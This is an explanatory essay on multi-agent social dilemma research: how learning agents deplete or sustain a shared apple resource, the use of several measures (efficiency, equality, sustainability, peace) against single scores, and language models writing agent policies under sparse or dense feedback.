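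### The experiment

Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, using its own neural network to estimate the future reward from each possible action. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes took a random one to explore. Its only reward was 1 for each apple it picked. It saw itself in blue and every rival in red, so it could not recognise a particular rival and retaliate for earlier overharvesting.

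One of the eight possible actions fired the beam. At the start of training every action was random, so the agents fired on about one step in eight. The share of random actions later fell to 10%, but each agent still fired by accident about once every 80 steps, or about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. A peace value (P) slightly below the number of agents is therefore not evidence that the agents had learned to fight.

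Perolat and colleagues also trained one agent alone on a small map. Its returns rose steadily, and it learned a nearly optimal way to harvest the map. An agent trained with this method can therefore learn restraint when restraint increases its own returns, as it does when the agent has no rivals.

The main run used a group of agents on the large open map. The paper does not state how many, but the later experiments on territory and inequality used twelve.

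### Three phases of training

Perolat and colleagues call roughly the first 900 episodes *naivety*. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they ran into. Apples were so plentiful that efficiency (U) was already close to its peak. The agents detected no benefit from firing the beam, so they soon stopped choosing to fire it, and peace (P) rose.

Sustainability (S) fell steadily throughout this phase because the agents were learning to head for the densest apples and collect them sooner. The stock still looked healthy, with plenty of apples on the map until the end of each episode. But S was already falling before U collapsed, so here it gave an early warning that total reward did not.

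The *tragedy* phase lasted from about episode 900 to about episode 1,500. The agents harvested so fast that the apples had no time to regrow, and both S and U dropped sharply. At the lowest point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. In a video from this phase, the map is bare after about 500 steps and nothing more can grow. S would be about 250 if the agents collected steadily until then, and lower if they took most of the apples early.

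Each agent had learned to reach apples before its rivals and was still getting better at it. Holding back alone would not have increased an agent's reward, so trial and error did not lead it to change.

From about episode 1,500, in the phase the paper calls *maturity*, agents learned to use the beam for another purpose, knocking out rivals where apples were scarce and taking the apples those rivals would have eaten. They later learned to do this even where apples were more plentiful. P declined steadily, while U and S recovered and eventually rose slightly above their starting levels. In a video of a typical late episode, the apples last until the end.

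The paper's account of these phases does not discuss equality. The experiments with walls, described below, cover it instead.

### Why fighting helped the apples recover

Tagging gives the apples more time to regrow by temporarily removing harvesters from the game. If twelve agents are playing and peace (P) is 9, an average of nine are harvesting at any moment. Keeping an average of three out takes 120 removals in a 1,000-step episode, or ten per agent.

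Restraint and tagging can both protect the stock, but an agent that leaves an apple on the tree bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone. Tagging a rival directly benefits the agent that does it by reducing competition for the next 25 steps, and the relief for the stock is a side effect. This would explain why self-interested agents learned to fight rather than show restraint.

Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam to test its role. S ended considerably lower, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. This is good evidence that tagging contributed to the recovery, but weaker evidence about how. The beam reduces the number of harvesters, but it also lets an agent guard an area, and an agent with an area to itself has a reason to look after it. A useful further test would remove agents at random, at the same rate as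 in the maturity phase. If S recovered just as well, the smaller number of harvesters would be the main explanation.

Later papers describe the recovery differently. Caftory and colleagues say that agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies in the maturity phase, and their summary of the phase omits the tagging. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among learning agents, attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors and rules out voluntary restraint. The fall in P and the run without the beam both support the second account. But restraint may still play a part, since an agent that has driven its rivals away can still choose how many apples to leave.

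The result also shows that P is not a reliable guide to the health of the stock. P can be high when the stock is ruined, as probably happened early in the tragedy phase, and low when the stock is healthy. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons, but in their control without the beam, the same learning often ended in depletion. The beam was also unusually mild. Conflict over a real fishery can destroy boats and kill people, and the game has no equivalent of those losses.

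### Later attempts to reproduce the recovery

The number of training runs behind the published curves is unclear. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, asked for this number in a review that is now public, but the final caption still does not give it.

Caftory and colleagues reproduced the phases with deep Q-learning, but only in a single run, and agents trained with a different algorithm never left the tragedy phase. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar failure in Harvest, where the collective reward of two baseline methods peaked quickly, then fell and settled well below the peak. Equality was high for every method, including the two that overharvested. Returns can remain nearly equal when all the agents run out of apples together, so a high equality score does not rule out depletion.

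Too much fighting can also waste a healthy stock, because agents aren't collecting apples while they are shooting. In a longer training run in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, one type of learner degenerated into fighting with beams in the commons game.

These studies used different maps and learning methods, so they do not refute the original result, but they suggest that the collapse is easier to reproduce than the recovery. Peace and sustainability moved in opposite directions in one simulated game with one learning method, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern wherever agents share a resource.

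### Group size

If fighting helps by reducing the number of harvesters, smaller groups should be able to keep the apples growing without it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents in a seven-player version of the commons game with four large apple patches and two small ones. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

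The experiment began with one agent and added the others one at a time. At each group size, the agents trained for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and the whole procedure ran five times from different random starting points. Every agent had its own network and received only its own reward.

A single agent collected more apples than any of the groups did in total. Groups of two, three and four agents still did well in all five runs. With five, six or seven agents, performance collapsed, and the agents quickly ate all the apples and left nothing to regrow.

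Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way agents share the losses from overharvesting. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of those losses, until overharvesting becomes worthwhile for it. In the five-site patch described earlier, this happens once there are four agents. The experiment's threshold is similar partly by coincidence, since its map and regrowth rule are different.

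*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which several populations draw on one resource that degrades as they extract more. At equilibrium, the resource level falls as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions the resource is never completely depleted. The jump between four and five agents is therefore specific to one game and one training procedure.

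The procedure could have caused the collapse, since the seven agents had already adapted to smaller groups. Willis and colleagues checked this by putting agents that had only played alone directly into a group of seven. These agents also failed to cooperate when each kept its own reward.

To find out how much the agents would have to care about one another, Willis and colleagues made them exchange rewards. Each agent kept a fraction s of every reward and divided the rest equally among the others:

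$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

An agent with s = 1 cares only about its own apples. In a game with seven agents, an agent with s = 1/7, or about 0.14, values everyone's apples equally. Starting from the selfish agents that had emptied the map, the researchers lowered s in stages. At s = 0.33, the average total reward was 295, with large differences between runs. At s = 0.29, it was 540, and all five runs had recovered. The researchers place the threshold for recovery, which they call the game's *self-interest level*, between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's.

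Even then, the seven agents together collected less than one agent alone. Willis and colleagues point out that under equal sharing, everyone would do better if one agent harvested as it had learned to alone and the other six stayed in an empty corner. This supports the view that the maturity phase was due in large part to having fewer active harvesters. The evidence is not conclusive, because each agent in a group of four also bears a larger share of any damage than it would in a group of seven. Tagging three of seven agents for 25 steps also reduces the number of harvesters, but it changes the incentives much less because the three return and share the apples later.

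### Territory

The experiment in which only one of twelve agents could use the beam tested the other possible explanation, that control over an area encourages restraint. Perolat and colleagues measured how widely each agent roamed by the variance of its position on the map. The armed agent stayed within a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. The stock inside its territory generally remained healthy. The eleven unarmed agents shared most of the map and usually stripped it.

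This fits the economic account of ownership, in which an owner spares the stock because it will get the later harvests. When the agents were unarmed, any of them could take what another left. Perolat and colleagues note that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and in laboratory experiments with people.

This outcome would have been hard to see if the researchers had reported the four measures only for the whole group. Suppose the armed agent collects apples steadily for 1,000 steps, with an average collection time of 500, while the other eleven run out halfway through and average 250. S is then about 271, which looks like ordinary depletion. One agent that preserves its territory barely affects an average over twelve, even though it could be responsible for nearly all the apples left on the map.

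### Walls and inequality

In the territory experiment, the armed agent had an advantage from the start. Perolat and colleagues also gave all twelve agents the beam and trained them on four maps to find out whether exclusion would emerge among equals. Three of the maps had the same number and arrangement of apples, so differences in results between them were due to the walls. On the fourth, apples grew more densely in one region, so they regrew faster there.

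| Map | Ease of exclusion | Effect of an early lead |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | high | lasted a long time, then faded |
| One entrance to each region, one richer region | high | persisted |
| Three entrances to each region | lower | none |
| No interior walls | lowest | none |

Equality was lower where exclusion was easier. An agent that learned to defend a doorway before the others did could keep most of the apples behind it for itself.

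A low equality value for each episode would not show whether the same agent won every time. To check, Perolat and colleagues identified the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training. Because they chose this agent for its early lead, only its later results are evidence of persistence. The other agents never caught up on the map with a richer region, but they eventually did on an otherwise identical map whose regions were equally rich. This suggests that lasting inequality needed both a doorway to defend and an unusually valuable region behind it.

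The walls that lower equality can also slow depletion, even when no agent defends the apples. Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent on their open map badly reduced the others' returns by taking the last apple in each patch. On the map with two rooms, similar damage took more than one selfish agent, because a lone agent that had stripped one room had to find the entrance to the other.

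### Schelling diagrams

The measures describe what a group did, but they do not show whether any agent would have gained by acting differently. Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to examine that. The diagrams are named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices between two options, such as whether to wear a helmet in hockey, where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each option.

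Here the choice is between a policy that uses the tagging beam and one that does not. The researchers ran simulations with different numbers of each type and plotted the average returns of taggers and non-taggers against the number of other agents that do not tag. If the taggers' curve is higher at every point, tagging is the *dominant* choice, meaning that it earns a higher return whatever the others do. Another curve shows the average return of the whole group.

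After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger reduced every other agent's returns. This makes sense if each extra non-tagger harvests freely and leaves the others in the game to do the same.

After 3,000 episodes, tagging was the dominant strategy. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for all twelve agents to tag, but the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. A NeurIPS reviewer thought the curve looked higher at six. Either way, the group did best with a mixture, but a non-tagger in that mixture could gain by starting to tag.

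The best mixture was also unequal, since taggers earned more than non-taggers at every point on the diagram. Once there were more than five non-taggers, replacing a tagger with another non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. A plausible reason is that the taggers faced fewer rivals who could tag them, while the non-taggers crowded into the rest of the map.

These conclusions apply only to the two policies in the comparison. An agent might do better with another policy, such as tagging only near its own patch, and the diagram would not show it. The choice of policies can also change the basic result. Willis and colleagues compared agents that had trained selfishly with agents that had trained under reward exchange, and found that the selfish policy earned more reward no matter how many others cooperated. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from groups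 that shared all rewards equally. In their version of the game, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, and gained by defecting only when some of the others defected.

Researchers can also define cooperation by rule. Demir and colleagues barred their cooperators from firing the beam and from picking apples in sparse areas, and these agents earned less than the defectors. But in the late-training diagram of Perolat and colleagues, a group with no taggers earned less on average than one with five, so firing the beam is not clearly a form of defection. A ban on tagging may help the group only if something else, such as the ban on picking in sparse areas, protects the apples.

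## Why a single score loses information

Efficiency (U) was about the same late in the 2017 training run as near the start, although the agents had gone from hardly using the beam to regularly knocking one another out of the game. Anyone who saw only U could have mistaken the later, violent behavior for peaceful behavior.

How much the lost information matters depends on what the score is for. People use scores to describe outcomes, diagnose failures, and rank outcomes to choose between them. Ranking ignores every difference that does not affect the choice, so a single number can rank outcomes well and still be useless for diagnosis. Arguments about *scalar* scores (single numbers) and *vector* scores (lists of numbers) often fail to distinguish these uses.

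### Describing an outcome

The four measures describe different aspects of an outcome, but they decompose it only in a loose sense. In a strict decomposition, the parts add up to the whole. In Gallego's Cleanup, for example, the group's total return is the number of apples it picks, minus the number of times it fires the cleaning beam, minus whatever it loses through the penalty beam. Efficiency (U), equality (E), sustainability (S) and peace (P) can't be added up this way because U is a reward per step, S is a time step, P is a number of agents, and E has no unit.

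The measures also overlap. U and E are computed from the same returns, and a group that depletes the resource early tends to lose on both U and S. In the 2017 run, U and S collapsed and recovered together, so for much of training the shape of either curve could be guessed from the other. Each added measure therefore adds less information than an independent one would. The measures are most useful together when their curves diverge, as when S was already falling while U was still high, or when P declined during the recovery.

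Perolat and colleagues use several measures because, they argue, no single number can adequately track the state of a group with mixed incentives, where the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A single learner's performance can be measured by its value function, the discounted reward it can expect from now on, and so can that of a team whose members all receive the same reward. In the commons game, each agent has its own return, and the rules don't determine how much of one agent's return is worth giving up for another's.

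The paper cites earlier work for this claim but does not prove it, and taken literally it is false. A program could write the four values one after another as the digits of a single long number and recover them later, but the size of that number would depend almost entirely on whichever measure came first. The claim can reasonably be read as saying that the rise or fall of a single number cannot show every change an observer would want to know about.

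During training, the agents kept getting better at finding and reaching apples while their returns fell. The returns alone could not show whether the agents were bad at harvesting or so good at it that they depleted the apples. A simple count of the apples left on the map would have revealed the depletion, so Perolat and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody could have detected such events without the four measures and their other analyses.

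### Diagnosing a failure

Gallego uses the term *feedback aliasing* for cases in which different failures produce the same score but need opposite corrections. His example is the number of agents that clean the river in Cleanup. The first few cleaners raise the group's total reward because a cleaner river lets more apples grow. Beyond some point, each additional cleaner lowers the total. A total below the peak can therefore come from either too few cleaners or too many.

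The invented numbers below illustrate this for ten agents. Each cleaner fires its beam 100 times and eats nothing, and the other agents only harvest. S is averaged over the agents that collect apples, since the cleaners have no collection time.

| Cleaners | Return of each cleaner | Return of each harvester | Total | Mean return | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 40 | 260 | 26 | 0.52 | 150 |
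| 3 | −100 | 120 | 540 | 54 | 0.14 | 500 |
| 6 | −100 | 215 | 260 | 26 | −1.91 | 500 |

With one cleaner, the harvesters pick the early apples, then waste builds up in the river and apples stop growing. With six, the river stays clean and four harvesters collect plenty of apples throughout the episode, but the group loses a lot of reward to cleaning it doesn't need. The mean return is 26 in both cases. The first group needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but a language model that must rewrite the agents' program can't tell from the mean return which change to make.

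S and E separate the two failures. In Gallego's account, a low S is a sign of too little cleaning, and a low E is a sign of too much, because many agents clean while a few take the reward. One of his baselines, a hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans, supports the claim about S. It had an S of only 16 in Cleanup, and its agents averaged about 10 apples each, nearly all from the opening steps.

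E is a less reliable guide. In the table, increasing the cleaners from one to three doubles the total but lowers E from 0.52 to 0.14. Anyone who read every fall in E as a sign of too many cleaners would stop adding them too early. E would also fail if the agents took turns to clean, because all ten could then finish with 26 and E would be 1 whether they cleaned too little or too much. S would still differ between the two cases, provided that every agent also ate.

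The strict decomposition of the total would show the problem here more directly than E and S do. The group with one cleaner picks 360 apples and loses 100 to cleaning, while the group with six picks 860 and loses 600. Aliasing is therefore a reason to give more feedback than one score, but it does not show that these four measures are the best choice. Replacing the mean with another single score does not necessarily help either. For instance, the lowest return is −100 in both groups.

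A second trial can also resolve the alias. If the group adds a cleaner and the mean return rises, the group had too few cleaners. Even under sparse feedback, Gallego's language models could make this kind of comparison, because they saw their previous program and the average rewards from earlier attempts. But aliasing still slows the search. The models had only three rounds of revision, and a round spent finding out whether to add or remove cleaners left fewer for improving the program. The next section considers whether aliasing accounts for the gains that Gallego measured.

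Gallego argues that Gathering has no such alias because agents there only need to reduce the overlap between their territories, so a higher score always indicates the right direction. This is debatable, because a low mean return could come from agents crowding around the same apples or from agents shooting one another. P would help distinguish the two.

### Ranking outcomes

Someone choosing which of two programs to keep, or setting a fishing quota, has to compare whole outcomes. Even with a perfect diagnosis, they must combine the measures or decide which takes priority.

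The most cautious rule is *Pareto dominance*. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. The four invented episodes from earlier can serve as an example: in A, each agent collects 100 apples at a steady rate; in B, each collects 50 early; in C, one agent collects 340 and the three it tags collect 20 each; and in D, each collects 50 late.

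A dominates B and C but not D, because D has a higher S. The rule assumes that a higher value is always better, but this is not true of S above the middle of the episode.

A small difference in one metric can also prevent dominance. In Gallego's Cleanup results, Gemini's best programs had an average U of 2.75, an E of 0.54 and an S of 433. The hand-written program that never cleans had a U of 0.10, an E of 0.61 and an S of 16. Gemini's programs earned more than 25 times as much reward but do not dominate the hand-written program, because their E is slightly lower.

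Economists usually apply the rule to each person's return, which can give a different answer. In the earlier levelling-down example, the richest agent in C loses 320 apples and nobody gains, so the original outcome dominates on individual returns. On U and E, neither outcome dominates, because U falls while E rises.

A *weighted sum* always gives a ranking. It multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results, so the weights have to convert apples per step, time steps and agents into a common unit. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. For example, episode B ranks above C when U and E have equal weights, but below C when the weight on U is more than three times the weight on E.

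Weighted sums have a deeper limitation, which three invented policies for ten agents illustrate. Here 1 is the highest attainable value of U.

| Policy | U | E | U × E |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent takes everything | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Middling harvest, middling equality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tiny harvest, perfectly shared | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

No policy dominates another, but no choice of weights selects the middle policy. If the two weights add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 0.5, while at least one of the extreme policies scores 0.55 or more. The middle policy lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards. A group could average 0.55 on both measures by alternating between the extremes over many episodes, but each episode would still score high on one measure and low on the other.

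A weighted sum also lets a gain on one measure make up for any loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), a paper on how AI systems handle conflicting values, argues that some requirements should not be traded off this way, and lists hard constraints and strict priorities among the alternatives. Under a hard constraint, the group in the commons game might have to maximise U while keeping at least a fixed number of apples on the map.

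A *product* does select the compromise in the table. The AI Economist, a 2022 study by Zheng and colleagues, uses one in a simulated economy where agents learn to earn income and a planner learns to tax them. The planner's objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Caftory and colleagues rank episodes of the commons game by U × E in some experiments, but they concede that a fixed scalar may not capture every trade-off.

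U × E has a simple interpretation. With R̄ for the mean return and D for the average gap between two randomly drawn agents, the Gini coefficient is D/(2R̄), so

$$U \times E = \frac{N}{T}\,\bar{R}\,(1-G) = \frac{N}{T}\left(\bar{R} - \frac{D}{2}\right)$$

The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. The expression in the last bracket is therefore the smaller return of two randomly drawn agents, on average. For a fixed group size and episode length, ranking by U × E is the same as ranking by that quantity.

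The product also avoids E's erratic behaviour when returns are negative, because the division by the total cancels out. In the earlier Cleanup example, where a small loss moved E from −138.3 to 141.7, the bracket moves only from −41.5 to −42.5. It is also defined when the total is zero.

*Maximin* uses the agents' returns directly instead of the measures, and selects the outcome in which the lowest return is highest. It can therefore separate outcomes with the same U and E, and ranks the earlier returns of 900, 100, 100 and 100 above those of 600, 600, 0 and 0. But it also ranks four agents with 21 apples each above a group with 20, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. Section 7 covers what happened when researchers asked language models to pursue maximin.

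The rules give the four episodes these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U + E | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10U + E | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| U × E | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Lowest return | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Every rule ranks A first, but C's rank depends on the rule. All of them tie B, where the harvest stopped early, with D, where it started late. That tie is reasonable if the map resets after each episode and only apples matter. But someone trying to find out why the agents collected only 50 apples each needs to know whether the harvest stopped early or started late, and the score doesn't show that.

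### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have also argued about single numbers. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which it defines as a scalar. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with only a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero still developed openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had tended to treat as separate problems with separate objectives.

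Silver and colleagues observe that a scalar reward can combine conflicting objectives by weighting them. They consider social intelligence from the point of view of one agent and treat the other agents as part of its environment. An agent that anticipates and influences the others usually gets more reward, so maximising reward should produce social skills where the environment demands them.

The results of the 2017 study fit the hypothesis. One scalar reward per agent was enough for the agents to learn to guard territory and remove rivals. It did not prevent depletion, but the hypothesis concerns only the abilities of individual agents, and a group of capable agents can still deplete a shared resource.

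Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a capable agent should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation. But they object that weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities, in which a lower-ranked objective only breaks ties.

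They also argue on practical grounds that an agent that learns about every objective separately can adapt quickly if its priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the combined number has no information about the individual objectives to use. A vector also makes the agent's choices easier to explain. After a bad outcome, an overseer could ask which trade-off the agent made and what would have happened under another. An agent with a single objective can report only the state it perceived and that its action maximised reward.

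Vectors also have drawbacks. Vamplew and colleagues note that certain games that always have a Nash equilibrium when payoffs are single numbers may have none when payoffs are vectors. They also acknowledge that an agent with vector rewards still needs a way to choose between vectors, and they propose a utility function for this. Since both sides expect the agent to compare outcomes eventually, much of the disagreement is about when and how to combine the objectives.

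The objection about concave fronts applies only to weighted sums. U × E is also a scalar, and it selected the compromise that no weighted sum could. A designer can turn it into a reward for each step by making that reward equal to the change in the score, so that the rewards add up to the final score. The same method works for maximin. If three agents have 5 apples and a fourth has 4, the reward for the next apple is 1 if the fourth agent takes it and 0 if any other agent does. The drawback is that the reward for an apple then depends on everything the agents have collected so far.

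Silver and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Later work has examined an older idea, the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. It holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what conditions a set of preferences must satisfy for this to be true.

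Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: preferences never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

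A fifth condition, on how preferences respond to delay, ensures that the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Without it, the first four conditions still guarantee a scalar reward, but computing that reward may require remembering the whole episode.

Reasonable aims for a commons can violate these conditions. Suppose a designer is indifferent between an episode in which agent 1 takes all the apples and one in which agent 2 does. Independence then requires the designer to be indifferent between either episode and a coin toss that decides who wins. A designer who prefers the coin toss because it gives both agents a fair chance violates independence. The order of averaging in E raises the same issue, since alternating winners score higher than a permanent winner only when E is computed from long-run average returns.

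Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose a designer ranks outcomes by the lowest return and uses the total only to break ties. In ten-agent Gathering, a score of 10,000 times the lowest return plus the total would correctly rank outcomes that are known for certain, because returns are whole numbers and the total stays well below 10,000. Under uncertainty, however, a 1% chance that the worst-off agent gets one apple fewer lowers the expected score by 100 points, so 101 extra apples for the others would outweigh it. The designer would refuse that exchange however many apples the others gained. In practice, a very large weight on the lowest return may be close enough.

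*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) focuses on completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared at all, which is different from being equally good. A scalar reward rules this view out. Abel and colleagues recommend being aware of what scalar reward excludes and staying open to other ways of stating goals, but they do not recommend abandoning it.

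Having several aims does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed function can combine an animal's different drives into one number. It finds more difficulty with goals that include a constraint, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a result by Miura that even vector rewards cannot express every task, if a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns a separate reward for each objective from people's preferences, still describes the sufficiency of scalar reward as contested.

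### Which job each argument reaches

The arguments for a single number are about ranking outcomes. Bowling and colleagues show when a scalar can represent a designer's preferences, and Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that maximizes one can become very capable. Neither claim implies that we can tell from the number what a group did or why it failed. A designer who cares only about total reward is right to rank the Cleanup groups with one and six cleaners as equal, but still needs to know which group should add cleaners.

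Vamplew and colleagues' point about explanation concerns diagnosis and is consistent with Gallego's account of aliasing. Their points about concave fronts and strict priorities concern ranking, but they count against particular ways of building the score and do not remove the need for a ranking. Incomparable values pose a more basic challenge, yet someone who thinks a larger harvest and a more peaceful group cannot be compared must still choose a policy.

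In 2017, Perolat and colleagues used the four measures to describe how a group of agents, each trained only on its own reward, changed over time. They never had to decide whether the group was better in its peaceful early phase than in its violent later one.

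## Policies written by a language model: one score against four measures

Perolat and colleagues used the four measures to help people follow what a group of agents was doing. In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (later retitled *Beyond Scalar Rewards*), Gallego (2026) gave them to a language model that was writing the agents' policy, and compared its programs with those of a model that received only the mean return. In Cleanup, the programs written with all four measures earned more on average. But Gallego compared very few programs, and when he ran the four-measure version again two months later, the averages were close to or below those of the original single-score programs.

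### The policy synthesis loop

In *policy synthesis*, a language model writes the agents' policy as a program, software tests it, and the model rewrites it using feedback from the test. Only the program changes, and the language model stays the same. Reinforcement learning instead improves a policy by adjusting the numbers in a table or a neural network over many episodes.

The model begins with a fixed description of the game. This covers the rules, the data that a program can read, and some ready-made functions, such as one that finds the way to the nearest apple. It also includes a short working program that sends each agent to the nearest apple and never fires a beam. The model's task is to write a Python function that takes the current state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. The loop then works as follows:

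1. The model explains its reasoning and writes the function.
2. Software checks the code for forbidden operations, such as opening files or using the network, and runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again, with at most three attempts.
3. Every agent runs the function for full episodes with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance events in an episode. The software computes the mean return and the four measures.
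4. The model receives its old code with the feedback and writes a new version.

The model revises its first program three times, so each run produces four programs. The published procedure returns the last one, even if an earlier one scored higher. This is a risk because extra revisions sometimes spoiled a working program, as Gallego reports in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*.

A program can read the whole map, including every agent's position and all the waste in the river. It can work out which agent is closest to an apple, or count the waste and decide how many agents should clean. The agents all run the same calculation on the same data, so they can agree without exchanging messages.

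### Sparse and dense feedback

Under *sparse feedback*, the model receives its previous code and one number, the mean return per agent. *Dense feedback* adds the four measures and a short definition of each. "Dense" means more information per evaluation, not more frequent reward. Both also include the average rewards from the model's earlier attempts. The request for the first program is the same under both, since there are no results to report yet.

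In the invented Cleanup example from the previous section, groups with one cleaner and with six had the same mean return. The two kinds of feedback would give the model these numbers, assuming that nobody fires the penalty beam:

| Group | Sparse feedback | Dense feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One cleaner | 26 | 26, U = 0.26, E = 0.52, S = 150, P = 10 |
| Six cleaners | 26 | 26, U = 0.26, E = −1.91, S = 500, P = 10 |

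Both versions of the prompt instruct the model to maximise reward per agent and state that all agents will run the same code. Neither encourages cooperation or competition. The four measures are therefore context and not a reward, and raising equality does not in itself improve the program's score. Given an E of −1.91, the model has to infer whether the inequality points to something that is keeping the mean reward low.

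Gallego found no sign in the averages that the extra measures led a model to sacrifice the harvest for perfect equality, for example by having every agent do the same job badly.

### Results

Gallego used ten agents and 1,000-step episodes in both games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote policies with the largest available reasoning budget. He ran each combination of game, model and feedback three times independently. The table gives the averages, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. "None" refers to the first program, before any feedback.

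| Game and model | Feedback | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | none | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) | −0.45 (−1.38 to 0.73) | 274 (158 to 421) |
| | sparse | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 (−0.47 to 0.47) | 386 (186 to 503) |
| | dense | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 (0.33 to 0.67) | 433 (297 to 501) |
| Cleanup, Claude | none | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) | −3.06 (−15.9 to 1.00) | 137 (19 to 214) |
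| | sparse | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 (−0.66 to −0.11) | 233 (225 to 245) |
| | dense | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.55) | 295 (209 to 456) |
| Gathering, Gemini | none | 3.71 (1.90 to 4.46) | 0.79 (0.35 to 0.96) | 443 (180 to 504) |
| | sparse | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (502 to 503) |
| | dense | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.97) | 503 (501 to 505) |
| Gathering, Claude | none | 1.85 (1.52 to 2.02) | 0.52 (0.35 to 0.63) | 299 (180 to 374) |
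| | sparse | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.87) | 403 (314 to 500) |
| | dense | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 0.84 (0.63 to 0.94) | 453 (356 to 502) |

Revision helped a great deal under both kinds of feedback. In Cleanup, Claude's first programs lost reward on average, but three rounds of revision with sparse feedback raised U to 1.14.

Dense feedback helped most in Cleanup, where Gemini's average U was 54% higher than under sparse feedback and Claude's was 20% higher. In Gathering, it barely changed the averages. Gemini had little room to improve there, since its sparse-feedback programs already collected 4.58 of a possible 4.8 apples per step. Claude had more room, but its average rose only from 3.47 to 3.53, and its results varied much more. Its best result under dense feedback was nearly as good as Gemini's, while its worst was below the average of its first programs.

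Equality also rose in Cleanup. Part of the rise comes from the larger totals, but the gaps between agents seem to have narrowed too. On a rough estimate from the averages for U and E, the gap between two randomly drawn agents fell from about 311 to 253 for Gemini and from about 335 to 249 for Claude.

### What the programs did differently

Gallego published excerpts from the best programs of runs he considered representative. In his account of Cleanup, dense feedback led to cleaning teams that grew with the pollution, while sparse feedback led to fixed teams. The conditions in the code show how many of the ten agents would clean at each level of waste:

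| Waste level | Cleaners, dense-feedback program | Cleaners, sparse-feedback program |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 to 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| above 0.80 | 7 | 4 |

The two programs differ less than Gallego's description suggests. Both add cleaners as waste builds up, and both always assign the same agents first. Their team sizes differ by at most one until the waste level reaches 0.8, when the dense-feedback program sends seven agents and the sparse-feedback program still sends four.

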